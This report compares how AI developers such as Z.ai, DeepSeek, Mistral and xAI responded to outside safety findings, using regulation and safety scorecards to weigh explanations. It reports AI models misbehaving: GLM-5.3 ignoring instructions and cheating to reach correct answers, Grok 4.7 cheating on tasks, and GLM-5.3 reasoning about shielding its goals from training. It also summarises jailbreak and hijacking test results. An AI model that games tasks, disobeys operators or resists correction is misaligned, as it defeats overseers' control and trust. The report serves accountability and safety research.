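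CAISI noted that Z.ai had published no results on hacking ability, agent security or safeguards. But GLM-5.2 resisted all the public hijacking attacks, which is unlikely to happen by luck. Z.ai had probably trained it against such attacks, and probably tested whether the training worked, without disclosing either.

There is no sign that CAISI contacted Z.ai before publishing. It did not need to, because it took the weights and recommended settings from Hugging Face, where they are public.

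### Z.ai delays the weights of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. It said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners would evaluate the model first. A researcher at Concordia AI knew of no other Chinese laboratory that had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying weights, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026).

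Z.ai also described three layers of protection. Filters outside the paid interface would catch abusive requests, a second check would examine the purpose of a task while the model worked on it, and the model itself would refuse dangerous requests. *Anthropic报告点名智谱GLM-5.3 称其网络安全能力增强*, in 证券时报, reports that Z.ai said plainly that only the third layer would still work once the weights were public. Z.ai made this admission two weeks before releasing the weights, while DeepSeek made much the same admission about R1 eight months after releasing its weights.

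Part of this fits CAISI's July findings. GLM-5.2 had refused openly malicious requests but not exploit development, and Z.ai now described training to reject malicious work and a check on a task's purpose. Z.ai also published scores for hacking ability, which CAISI had noted were missing for GLM-5.2. One was for ExploitBench, the benchmark CAISI had used. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on it, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2, according to *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全* (吕, 2026).

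Other explanations are at least as good. Z.ai did not credit CAISI. It wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's hacking ability had grown faster than expected, which would be reason enough for extra care. Anthropic had set an example in April by giving only selected defenders access to its Claude Mythos Preview. The scores also helped Z.ai sell the model, since it launched OpenVuln, a service for finding software flaws, on the same day.

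Z.ai opposed permanent restrictions like the one Anthropic had chosen. It argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have strong defensive tools too, according to Baptista and Chen of Reuters. This is a serious argument, because a volunteer who maintains widely used software may have no other way to find its flaws before a criminal does. It is weaker as a defence of poor refusal training, which makes the same tool easier for the criminal to use.

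The two-week delay looks more like preparation for a release than a test that GLM-5.3 could fail. Z.ai stated its length before the partners had finished, and NIST recorded that the weights came out on schedule. Z.ai is not known to have published what the partners tested, what they found or what result would have led to a longer delay. The delay was a stronger response than a statement but weaker than a standing rule.

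Z.ai used the term "red team" for a project that searched other people's software for flaws, which is easy to confuse with safety testing of its models. Its partners included Tsinghua University, the security company Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu laboratory. The teams found 2,436 flaws, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity, in 269 software projects and began reporting them to Chinese national databases. The work may have made a lot of software safer, but it did not test whether GLM-5.3 would refuse to help a criminal.

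Z.ai handled the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash differently. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, people had already been using the model on OpenRouter, where it was listed anonymously as Ox Alpha, when Z.ai confirmed what it was and released the weights. Outsiders could test Ox Alpha, but they could not send findings to its developer without knowing who the developer was.

### What outsiders found in GLM-5.3

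Several testers confirmed that GLM-5.3 was good at hacking. In an assessment published on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights came out, CAISI judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Anthropic's researchers ran 410 attempts on ExploitBench, in which GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit 50 times and Claude Mythos Preview 56 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai's own scores show a similar increase, so the company seems to have reported the model's ability accurately.

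The finding that called for a response came from an Anthropic post, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, in which Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same attacks never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and favours restricted access to models of this kind, and its comparison gave Claude the benefit of filters that a downloaded model doesn't have. Still, an attacker with the weights faces only the model's own refusals, the one layer that Z.ai had said would remain. Even at the lowest rate, 64%, an attacker who could try again would seldom need many attempts.

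Fasano and colleagues wrote that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards". This is fair to say of the weights, but it overlooks the filters that Z.ai described for its hosted service. Z.ai could have made this point in reply or published its own refusal rates. English and Chinese news coverage appears to contain no reply from the company. Securities Times (证券时报) covered the criticism the next day and compared it with what Z.ai had said in August, but included no new comment from the company.

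Z.ai also had a commercial reason not to tighten GLM-5.3's refusals very far, because many of its cybersecurity customers need a model that will write exploits. On 16 September the company announced that cybersecurity had become the first specialised field in which the model earned substantial revenue, and that 100 security organisations had built GLM models into their products and work.

In October, Irregular, an AI security research company, tested GLM-5.3's ability to carry out cyberattacks and whether it followed instructions. The model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This measure is generous because it treats one success in many attempts the same as success every time.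 In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) described some of this behaviour as cheating.

The second result matters to the security companies that buy the model as well as to potential victims. A tester who tells an agent to stay away from a customer's live systems relies on it to obey. Refusal training does not address the risk that the agent disobeys, because the tester has no bad intentions.

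The same month, the safety organisation Apollo Research reported that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, without prompting, about how its actions in training would shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. A model that behaves well in training only to avoid being changed would be hard to correct by further training. Z.ai is in the best position to investigate because it can search the reasoning that GLM-5.3 produced during training.

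### Findings and responses compared

The table sets the main findings beside what each company is known to have done afterwards.

| Outside finding | Type | Known public response |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking trails American models and repeats party talking points in Chinese (CAISI, December 2025) | Capability and censorship | None on CAISI's page |
| Kimi K3 attempts attacks despite its safeguards (UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026) | Capability and safety | None on the institutes' page |
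| GLM-5.2 is strong at security work and may be a distilled model (Graphistry and Semgrep, June 2026) | Capability and a legal accusation | No response to Axios |
| GLM-5.2 resists hijacking but never refuses exploit development (CAISI, July 2026) | Capability and safety | No direct reply; delayed weights and new safeguards for the next model |
| Simple attacks get past GLM-5.3's safeguards (Anthropic, September 2026) | Capability and safety | None in English or Chinese news coverage |
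| GLM-5.3 ignores instructions (Irregular, October 2026) | Safety | None known |
| GLM-5.3 reasons about how training will shape future models (Apollo, October 2026) | Safety | None known |

The delay of GLM-5.3's weights came before the last three findings, so it can't be a response to them. Neither company is known to have announced a repair to a released model because of any finding in the table.

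### What silence can show

A developer that says nothing about a finding may be ignoring it, or may be working on the problem and see no benefit in saying so. Silence is evidence of inaction only to the extent that a developer doing the work would usually speak up. If the two explanations start out equally likely, and if all developers ignoring a foreign agency's finding and nine in ten of those acting on it would say nothing, silence raises the probability of inaction from 50% to only about 53% (1 ÷ 1.9).

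Missing test results can be stronger evidence that a developer did no testing. If the probability of no testing started at 50%, and only three in ten developers that had tested a model would leave the results out of its release documents, missing results would raise that probability to about 77% (1 ÷ 1.3). These figures are invented, and three in ten is probably too low for these two companies. GLM-5.2 did well against hijacking although Z.ai had published no results on agent security. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored above 99 out of 100 for resistance to prompt injection in Ubicloud's comparison, although CAISI had not reported a hijacking weakness in K2 Thinking that might have prompted Moonshot to improve it.

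Z.ai also has more to lose from a public admission than a private company. It listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and its market value rose from $7 billion to about $65 billion by mid-July. A statement that attackers could easily misuse its flagship model might alarm shareholders as well as customers. This could explain why Z.ai warned of GLM-5.3's dangerous skill at launch, when the warning also advertised the model, but did not respond when Anthropic criticized the model's safeguards six weeks later.

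A developer's next model is usually better evidence of how it responded to a finding than its public reply. If the simple attacks Anthropic used in September fail against the next GLM model, Z.ai probably worked on them, whatever it says. If they succeed, either Z.ai did not try to stop them or its attempt failed. Outsiders can also test whether Moonshot's next model attempts attacks as readily as K3 did.

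In December 2025, METR still listed Z.ai and Mistral among the companies that had not published the safety frameworks they promised at the Seoul summit. With such a framework, outsiders would have known in advance which test results would make Z.ai delay GLM-5.3 and which would end the delay. Moonshot had not signed the commitments at the summit, so it broke no promise made there by not publishing a framework.

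## How the cases compare, and what else could explain the changes

The table gives the strongest known response to each main finding, on the scale from no public reply to a standing rule. It also includes changes a developer made without mentioning the finding, if they came soon after the finding and concerned the same fault. DeepSeek's measures of late 2026 have their own row because they were not a response to any single finding.

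| Developer and finding | Strongest known response | Time to response | Effect on later releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek: R1 gives way to jailbreaks (KELA and Cisco, January 2025) | No public reply | – | V4 Pro still weak against jailbreaks |
| DeepSeek: database open to anyone (Wiz, January 2025) | Fix | Prompt, according to Wiz | Not applicable |
| DeepSeek: R1 paper lacks safety results (*Nature*'s referees, 2025) | Published test results | At most seven months | No known results with V3.1, V3.2 or V4 |
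| DeepSeek: planted instructions hijack its agents (CAISI, September 2025) | No public reply | – | V4 Pro still far behind rivals |
| DeepSeek: all findings on R1 and V4 together | Commissioned outside test and standing rule | 22 months after the first R1 tests | Too early to tell |
| Mistral: Pixtral writes child exploitation and weapons text (Enkrypt AI, May 2025) | Statement | Days | No known safety results for Large 3 or Medium 3.5 |
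| Mistral: Le Chat repeats state propaganda (NewsGuard, April 2026) | No public reply | – | Unknown |
| xAI: Grok 4 has no system card (researchers at rivals, July 2025) | Published test results and standing rule | About five weeks | Cards up to Grok 4.6, but no numerical limits since June 2026 |
| xAI: Grok undresses people in photographs (users and journalists, from December 2025) | Fix | Two to three weeks | No published image tests |
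| xAI: Grok 4.7 cheats on tasks (Gray Swan, December 2026) | None yet | – | Too early to tell |
| Moonshot AI: Kimi K3 attempts attacks (UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026) | No known reply | – | Too early to tell |
| Z.ai: GLM-5.2 never refuses to build exploits (CAISI, July 2026) | Possible fix: new safeguards and delayed weights for GLM-5.3 | About five weeks | Simple attacks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards |
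| Z.ai: weak safeguards in GLM-5.3 (Anthropic, September 2026) | No known reply | – | Too early to tell |

Of the five developers, only xAI is known to have published safety tests with several successive models. DeepSeek reached a higher level on the scale, but it has not yet released a model under its new rule.

### Leverage, severity and ease of repair

Outsiders differ in what they can do to a developer that ignores them. *Nature* could have rejected DeepSeek's paper. A cloud host can stop offering a model, a customer can cancel a contract, and a regulator can fine a company or block its service. Cisco and Enkrypt could only publish critical reports, which might embarrass the developer. CAISI was in much the same position, although other parts of the US government can restrict a company's trade.

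DeepSeek gave R1's referees a safety report but never publicly acknowledged Cisco's test of the model, which fits the idea that critics' leverage matters.

The rest of the table gives this idea modest support. Eleven findings remain after excluding DeepSeek's late measures and the Grok 4.7 result, which is only days old. In two of them, outsiders could directly withhold or impose something. These outsiders were *Nature*'s referees and the governments that blocked Grok or investigated its image editing. Both times the developer made a fix or went further. Developers did the same in three of the other nine cases, if we generously count Z.ai's new safeguards as a response to CAISI. But two cases are very few. If leverage made no difference, there would still be about an 18% chance (5/11 × 4/10) that both were among the five cases where the developer made a fix or went further.

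Severity predicts the responses less well. Six of the eleven findings concerned sexual exploitation, weapons or substantial help with crime, and developers made at least a fix in two of those six, compared with three of the five milder cases. Enkrypt's finding about child exploitation and weapons was arguably the gravest, but Mistral answered it with only a statement. xAI responded to complaints about a missing document with a document, a set of test results and two numerical limits.

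The leverage explanation doesn't fit that xAI response, because researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had no leverage over the company. It also doesn't fit Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3, if CAISI's findings contributed to the delay. DeepSeek took its strongest steps with Concordia, a consultancy it was paying, which could not have punished it for doing nothing.

Some outsiders had leverage and made little use of it. Amazon kept Pixtral-Large on its service for more than a year after Enkrypt's report. Microsoft warned customers about Grok 4 while selling them access to it. The governments that obtained safety promises at Seoul set no penalty for breaking them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recorded that Mistral and Z.ai still had no published framework in June 2026, two years after Seoul. Customers can also push a developer away from safety, as those who want Z.ai's models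 to write exploits may do.

Developers' responses track how hard the fault was to repair more closely than they track leverage or severity. In five cases the developer could do most of the work on its own servers or by running and writing up tests: the database, the R1 paper, the Grok 4 card, Grok's image editing and Le Chat's use of propaganda sites. Developers acted in four of the five. Addressing the other six findings would mainly have required retraining a model, and only Z.ai did anything that looks like a response. If difficulty of repair were unrelated to whether developers responded, a split at least this favourable to the easier repairs would occur about 7% of the time.

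That figure makes the explanation look somewhat stronger than it is, because sorting faults into easy and hard is a judgement, and the outcomes were already known. The effect of ease is also hard to separate from that of leverage. The referees had power over DeepSeek, but what they asked for also took few resources compared with training a model. An outsider without any power may still get a result by asking for a specific test or document.

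### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

European law is the strongest rival explanation for what xAI did. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines on 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models they put on the European market before the duties began. On 10 July 2025, the day after xAI presented Grok 4, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show they comply with the Act.

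The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models, those that pose a "systemic risk". Signatories must always examine four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They write scenarios of how each harm could happen, then test the model with state-of-the-art methods. Some of this testing must be open-ended, so that evaluators can find abilities that benchmarks miss. Signatories also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. They send their framework and model reports to the EU's AI Office, but they only have to publish summaries, and only if these help to assess or reduce the risks.

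xAI signed the safety chapter alone, at the end of July 2025. Its first model card followed on 20 August, 18 days after the duties began, and mentioned the EU. The law could well explain why xAI had a framework and test results ready that month. It explains less well why the company made them public. The code did not require a public card, and if xAI was already selling Grok 4 in Europe in July, the Act gave it two more years for that model. Public criticism is the better explanation for the decision to publish.

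xAI's later documents show the code's influence more clearly. In its August 2025 framework, the company dealt with two broad dangers, malicious use and loss of control. The version that took effect on 30 June 2026, a month before enforcement began, covers the code's four.

DeepSeek chose almost the same four areas in December 2026 and adopted the term "systemic risk". It has taken no public position on the code, according to the Future of Life Institute, but the Act applies to foreign companies that put models on the European market. European law could therefore explain the scope of DeepSeek's policy, but it is a poor explanation for the R1 safety report, because DeepSeek was already collecting benchmark scores in April 2025, before the code was final.

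Mistral signed the whole code but has since published no known safety results for its main models. This is some evidence against the expectation that European law will produce visible testing, but the safety chapter does not bind Mistral for Large 3, and the company may have sent the AI Office reports on other models without publishing them.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. By the time such a company deploys a new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

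The law explains xAI's December 2025 revision of its framework, which the company made in order to comply. It may also explain why xAI mentioned outside testers in some of its 2026 cards without naming them, because the law requires companies to disclose the extent of testers' involvement but does not explicitly require their names. It cannot have compelled xAI to publish the Grok 4 card, which came out before the governor signed the bill in September 2025.

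The law also did not make xAI publish on time. The company had rewritten its framework to comply with the law, but it dated its card for Grok 4.5 six days after the launch. That was late under the law unless xAI had already published the required summaries elsewhere.

New York's RAISE Act requires similar summaries and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it can explain only changes that developers made in preparation for it. None of the Chinese developers has publicly linked a change to either state's law, and the revenue threshold probably excludes some of them.

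### Chinese rules and industry commitments

Chinese regulation gives DeepSeek and Z.ai strong reasons to run content-safety tests. Under national rules from 2023, companies must assess the security of public AI services before deployment and register their algorithms. The assessment method comes from a national standard that is formally voluntary, but regulators use it to judge whether a company has met its binding duties. Fines can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, and the authorities can suspend a service or remove it from app stores.

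These rules could explain DeepSeek's guardrails and much of its in-house question set, even if *Nature* had no influence. They may also explain some of the silence. A provider that discovers unlawful output must remove it, retrain or adjust the model where necessary, and report to the authorities. A Chinese company could do all of this after an outside finding without telling the public.

As of June 2026, the Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule or standard that explicitly addressed severe risks. A draft standard from Shanghai names several dangerous abilities, including help with biological weapons, deception and self-replication, but its specific testing requirement covers only cyberattacks. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a national policy document without legal force, recommends regular safety tests and attention to loss of control.

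On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up its work on AI law and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). DeepSeek posted its release policy exactly one month later. That is a short time to write such a policy, but Chinese companies often adapt to rules that are still in draft, partly to keep regulators' goodwill. The prospect of legislation could explain DeepSeek's policy and perhaps Z.ai's caution over GLM-5.3, but not why Moonshot, which faces the same government, made no comparable change after the findings on Kimi K3.

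DeepSeek's policy sets a minimum of seven members for its new committee. Chinese trial regulations on ethics review, in force since December 2023, require organisations doing sensitive AI research to set up an ethics committee with the same minimum. No outside tester had asked for such a committee, and the match suggests that the company built its oversight partly around the Chinese requirement.

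Industry safety pledges predate all of the findings. In December 2024, DeepSeek and Zhipu were among the Chinese companies that signed safety commitments published by CAICT. They promised to prioritize safety evaluations and to strengthen their assessment of how people could abuse AI in "frontier fields". DeepSeek released R1 a month later with no safety results. The pledge may have encouraged private testing, including the severe-risk evaluation that DeepSeek reportedly withheld, but it can't explain why the company did not adopt a public rule until two years after signing.

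The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, first published in July 2025, better explains what that rule contains, because DeepSeek took its red lines from the framework. It does not explain the changes at xAI. It is also hardly an alternative to outside influence, since Concordia, an outside safety organisation, helped to write it. DeepSeek had left critical reports unanswered for nearly two years before it borrowed the framework's standards, which suggests that a usable procedure in Chinese may have influenced it more than another bad test result would have.

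### Rivals, stronger models and the views of company leaders

A company may also copy what its competitors do. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this. It scored 13 developers on what they disclose, and the five that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all finished in the middle of the ranking. The researchers suggested that large companies want to avoid a very low place but see little gain in a high one. DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI were not members of the forum.

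Imitation could explain xAI's first model card, but it is almost impossible to separate from the criticism, because critics were complaining that xAI had not done what its rivals did. Imitation could also explain the changes at Z.ai and DeepSeek. Four months after Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights. DeepSeek published its policy shortly after Tencent had an outside group test a model before release. Mistral competes with the same companies but has not followed them. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes differences in disclosure mainly to each company's own priorities, and Mistral's record fits that view.

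Z.ai and DeepSeek both gave rising capability as a reason for their measures, and by mid-2026 they had good reason for concern. Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, and in June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend a related model, Fable 5, within days of its release. Other developers could reasonably expect governments to intervene when a model became good enough at hacking.

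Still, the companies with more capable models did not always respond more cautiously. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, but there is no report that Moonshot held back its weights. V4 Pro was weaker at offensive hacking than the best open-weight models, yet DeepSeek wrote the most detailed release policy of the four open-weight developers. Capability as an explanation fits Z.ai best, because the company announced its delay together with a much higher ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3.

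Leaders' beliefs may matter too. Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. No other head of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index signed it. The institute's reviewers judged Mistral the most dismissive of severe AI risks. These attitudes fit Z.ai's delay and Mistral's lack of interest in publishing tests, but they don't explain why both companies broke the same promise to publish a framework.

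### Stanford's transparency index

Two public scorecards make it possible to compare developers without matching each response to a finding. The older one, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), comes from Stanford University's research centre CRFM and colleagues elsewhere. It awards one point for each of 100 kinds of information that a developer discloses. The average score in the newest edition, from December 2025, was 41, down from 58 a year earlier. DeepSeek scored 32. xAI scored 14, tied for last with the image company Midjourney. Mistral's score fell by 37 points to about 18. The index did not cover Moonshot or Z.ai.

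Much of the fall in Mistral's score after the Pixtral report may come from how the researchers scored the company rather than from a collapse in openness. They changed the indicators in 2025 and made several harder to satisfy. Mistral also wrote its own submission in 2024, whereas the Stanford team had to gather the company's information a year later. Wan and colleagues found that developers who prepare their own reports score considerably higher, so scores partly reflect the effort a developer puts into the index.

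The total is also a poor measure of safety testing. Only ten of the 100 indicators concern risks and the measures against them, fewer than the twelve on how a developer acquires training data. A company that began publishing excellent safety tests could gain at most a few points, and it could lose as many if it stopped naming its data sources.

The individual answers in Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, which covers Medium 3, are more useful. The assessors found no disclosed risk evaluation, no outside test before release and no contracted risk evaluator. They found Mistral's promise to stress-test its models for child sexual abuse material, but gave no point for it because the company had not described specific measures. These findings support the evidence from Mistral's own release documents.

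Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* shows how such grading can go wrong. The assessors gave R1 zero for risk evaluation and commented that no information was available, yet elsewhere the report cites the supplement to the *Nature* paper, which contains DeepSeek's safety report. The zero is correct because a developer earns the point only by publishing results when it releases the model, and DeepSeek published its results eight months later. But the comment is wrong, and a reader who relied on it would miss the largest set of safety results that DeepSeek itself has published.

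The rule also gives developers the point for publishing results, whatever they show. In the researchers' example of a good answer, a developer earns it by listing HarmBench attack success rates for five kinds of harm. DeepSeek could have earned it in January 2025 by publishing a short table showing that R1 failed most of the test.

The same index gives a rough check on the European explanation. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the EU's code scored slightly higher than others, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. Mistral had signed but still finished near the bottom. But the duties had been in force for only a few months, so a later edition of the index would be a fairer test.

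### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index is more relevant to testing. Seven outside experts read evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, choose how much weight to give each indicator, and award grades. The institute averages the grades on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic scored highest, at 2.66. Z.ai received 0.88, xAI 0.65, DeepSeek 0.47 and Mistral 0.33, the lowest score. Moonshot was not included.

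The next table compares these grades with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), which did not cover Mistral. "Current harms" includes scores on safety benchmarks, and "information sharing" covers disclosure and public commitments.

| Developer | Overall, December 2025 to July 2026 | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
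| Z.ai | D to D- | D to C- | D- to D- | C- to D |
| xAI | D to F | F to F | D+ to D | C to D |
| DeepSeek | D to F | D+ to D- | F to F | C- to D- |
| Mistral | Not graded, then F | F | F | D- |

None of the three developers with two sets of grades improved overall, so the index shows no sign that a year and a half of outside findings had raised standards by mid-2026. Z.ai's grade rose on current harms and fell on information sharing, as one would expect if a company made its models safer without telling anyone. This is weak evidence that Z.ai did so, because the institute added two indicators to the current-harms area between the editions, one on real incidents and one on military use.

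Some of the decline may also reflect less cooperation with the institute. xAI did not return its survey, for the first time since the index began. DeepSeek and Mistral did not return theirs either, but Z.ai did, so the reviewers had more to read about Z.ai. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor disclosure from poor practice. It also takes companies' official reports as truthful, so xAI would get credit for reporting a refusal rate near 100% even if Grok 4 was still answering dangerous questions.

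One of the institute's founders, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. The institute limited this problem by choosing reviewers without conflicts of interest and keeping their individual grades confidential, but a reader may still reasonably question a ranking that puts Anthropic first. The concern matters little for the grades given to DeepSeek and Mistral, because the reviewers had no tests of dangerous capabilities to grade for V4 or Large 3.

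A bigger weakness is that the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 and before DeepSeek published anything about severe risks. Some of the evidence was already out of date by then. The reviewers assessed xAI on its August 2025 framework and the model card for Grok 4.1, although the company had revised the framework in December and published a card for Grok 4.20 in April. The July grades therefore cannot show whether the changes of late 2026 were real, and they may understate what xAI had disclosed by June.

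A scorecard that tests models directly avoids several of these problems, because a developer can't raise its score by writing a longer card or lose points by ignoring a survey. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced one on 1 December. It combines four public evaluations with a new one that checks whether refusals hold up against common adversarial techniques, and also measures whether models still answer harmless requests. Developers could still train their models on the public evaluations, and a good score would show only that a model refuses well, not whether it tampers with its own shutdown or what someone could do with the weights after removing the refusals.
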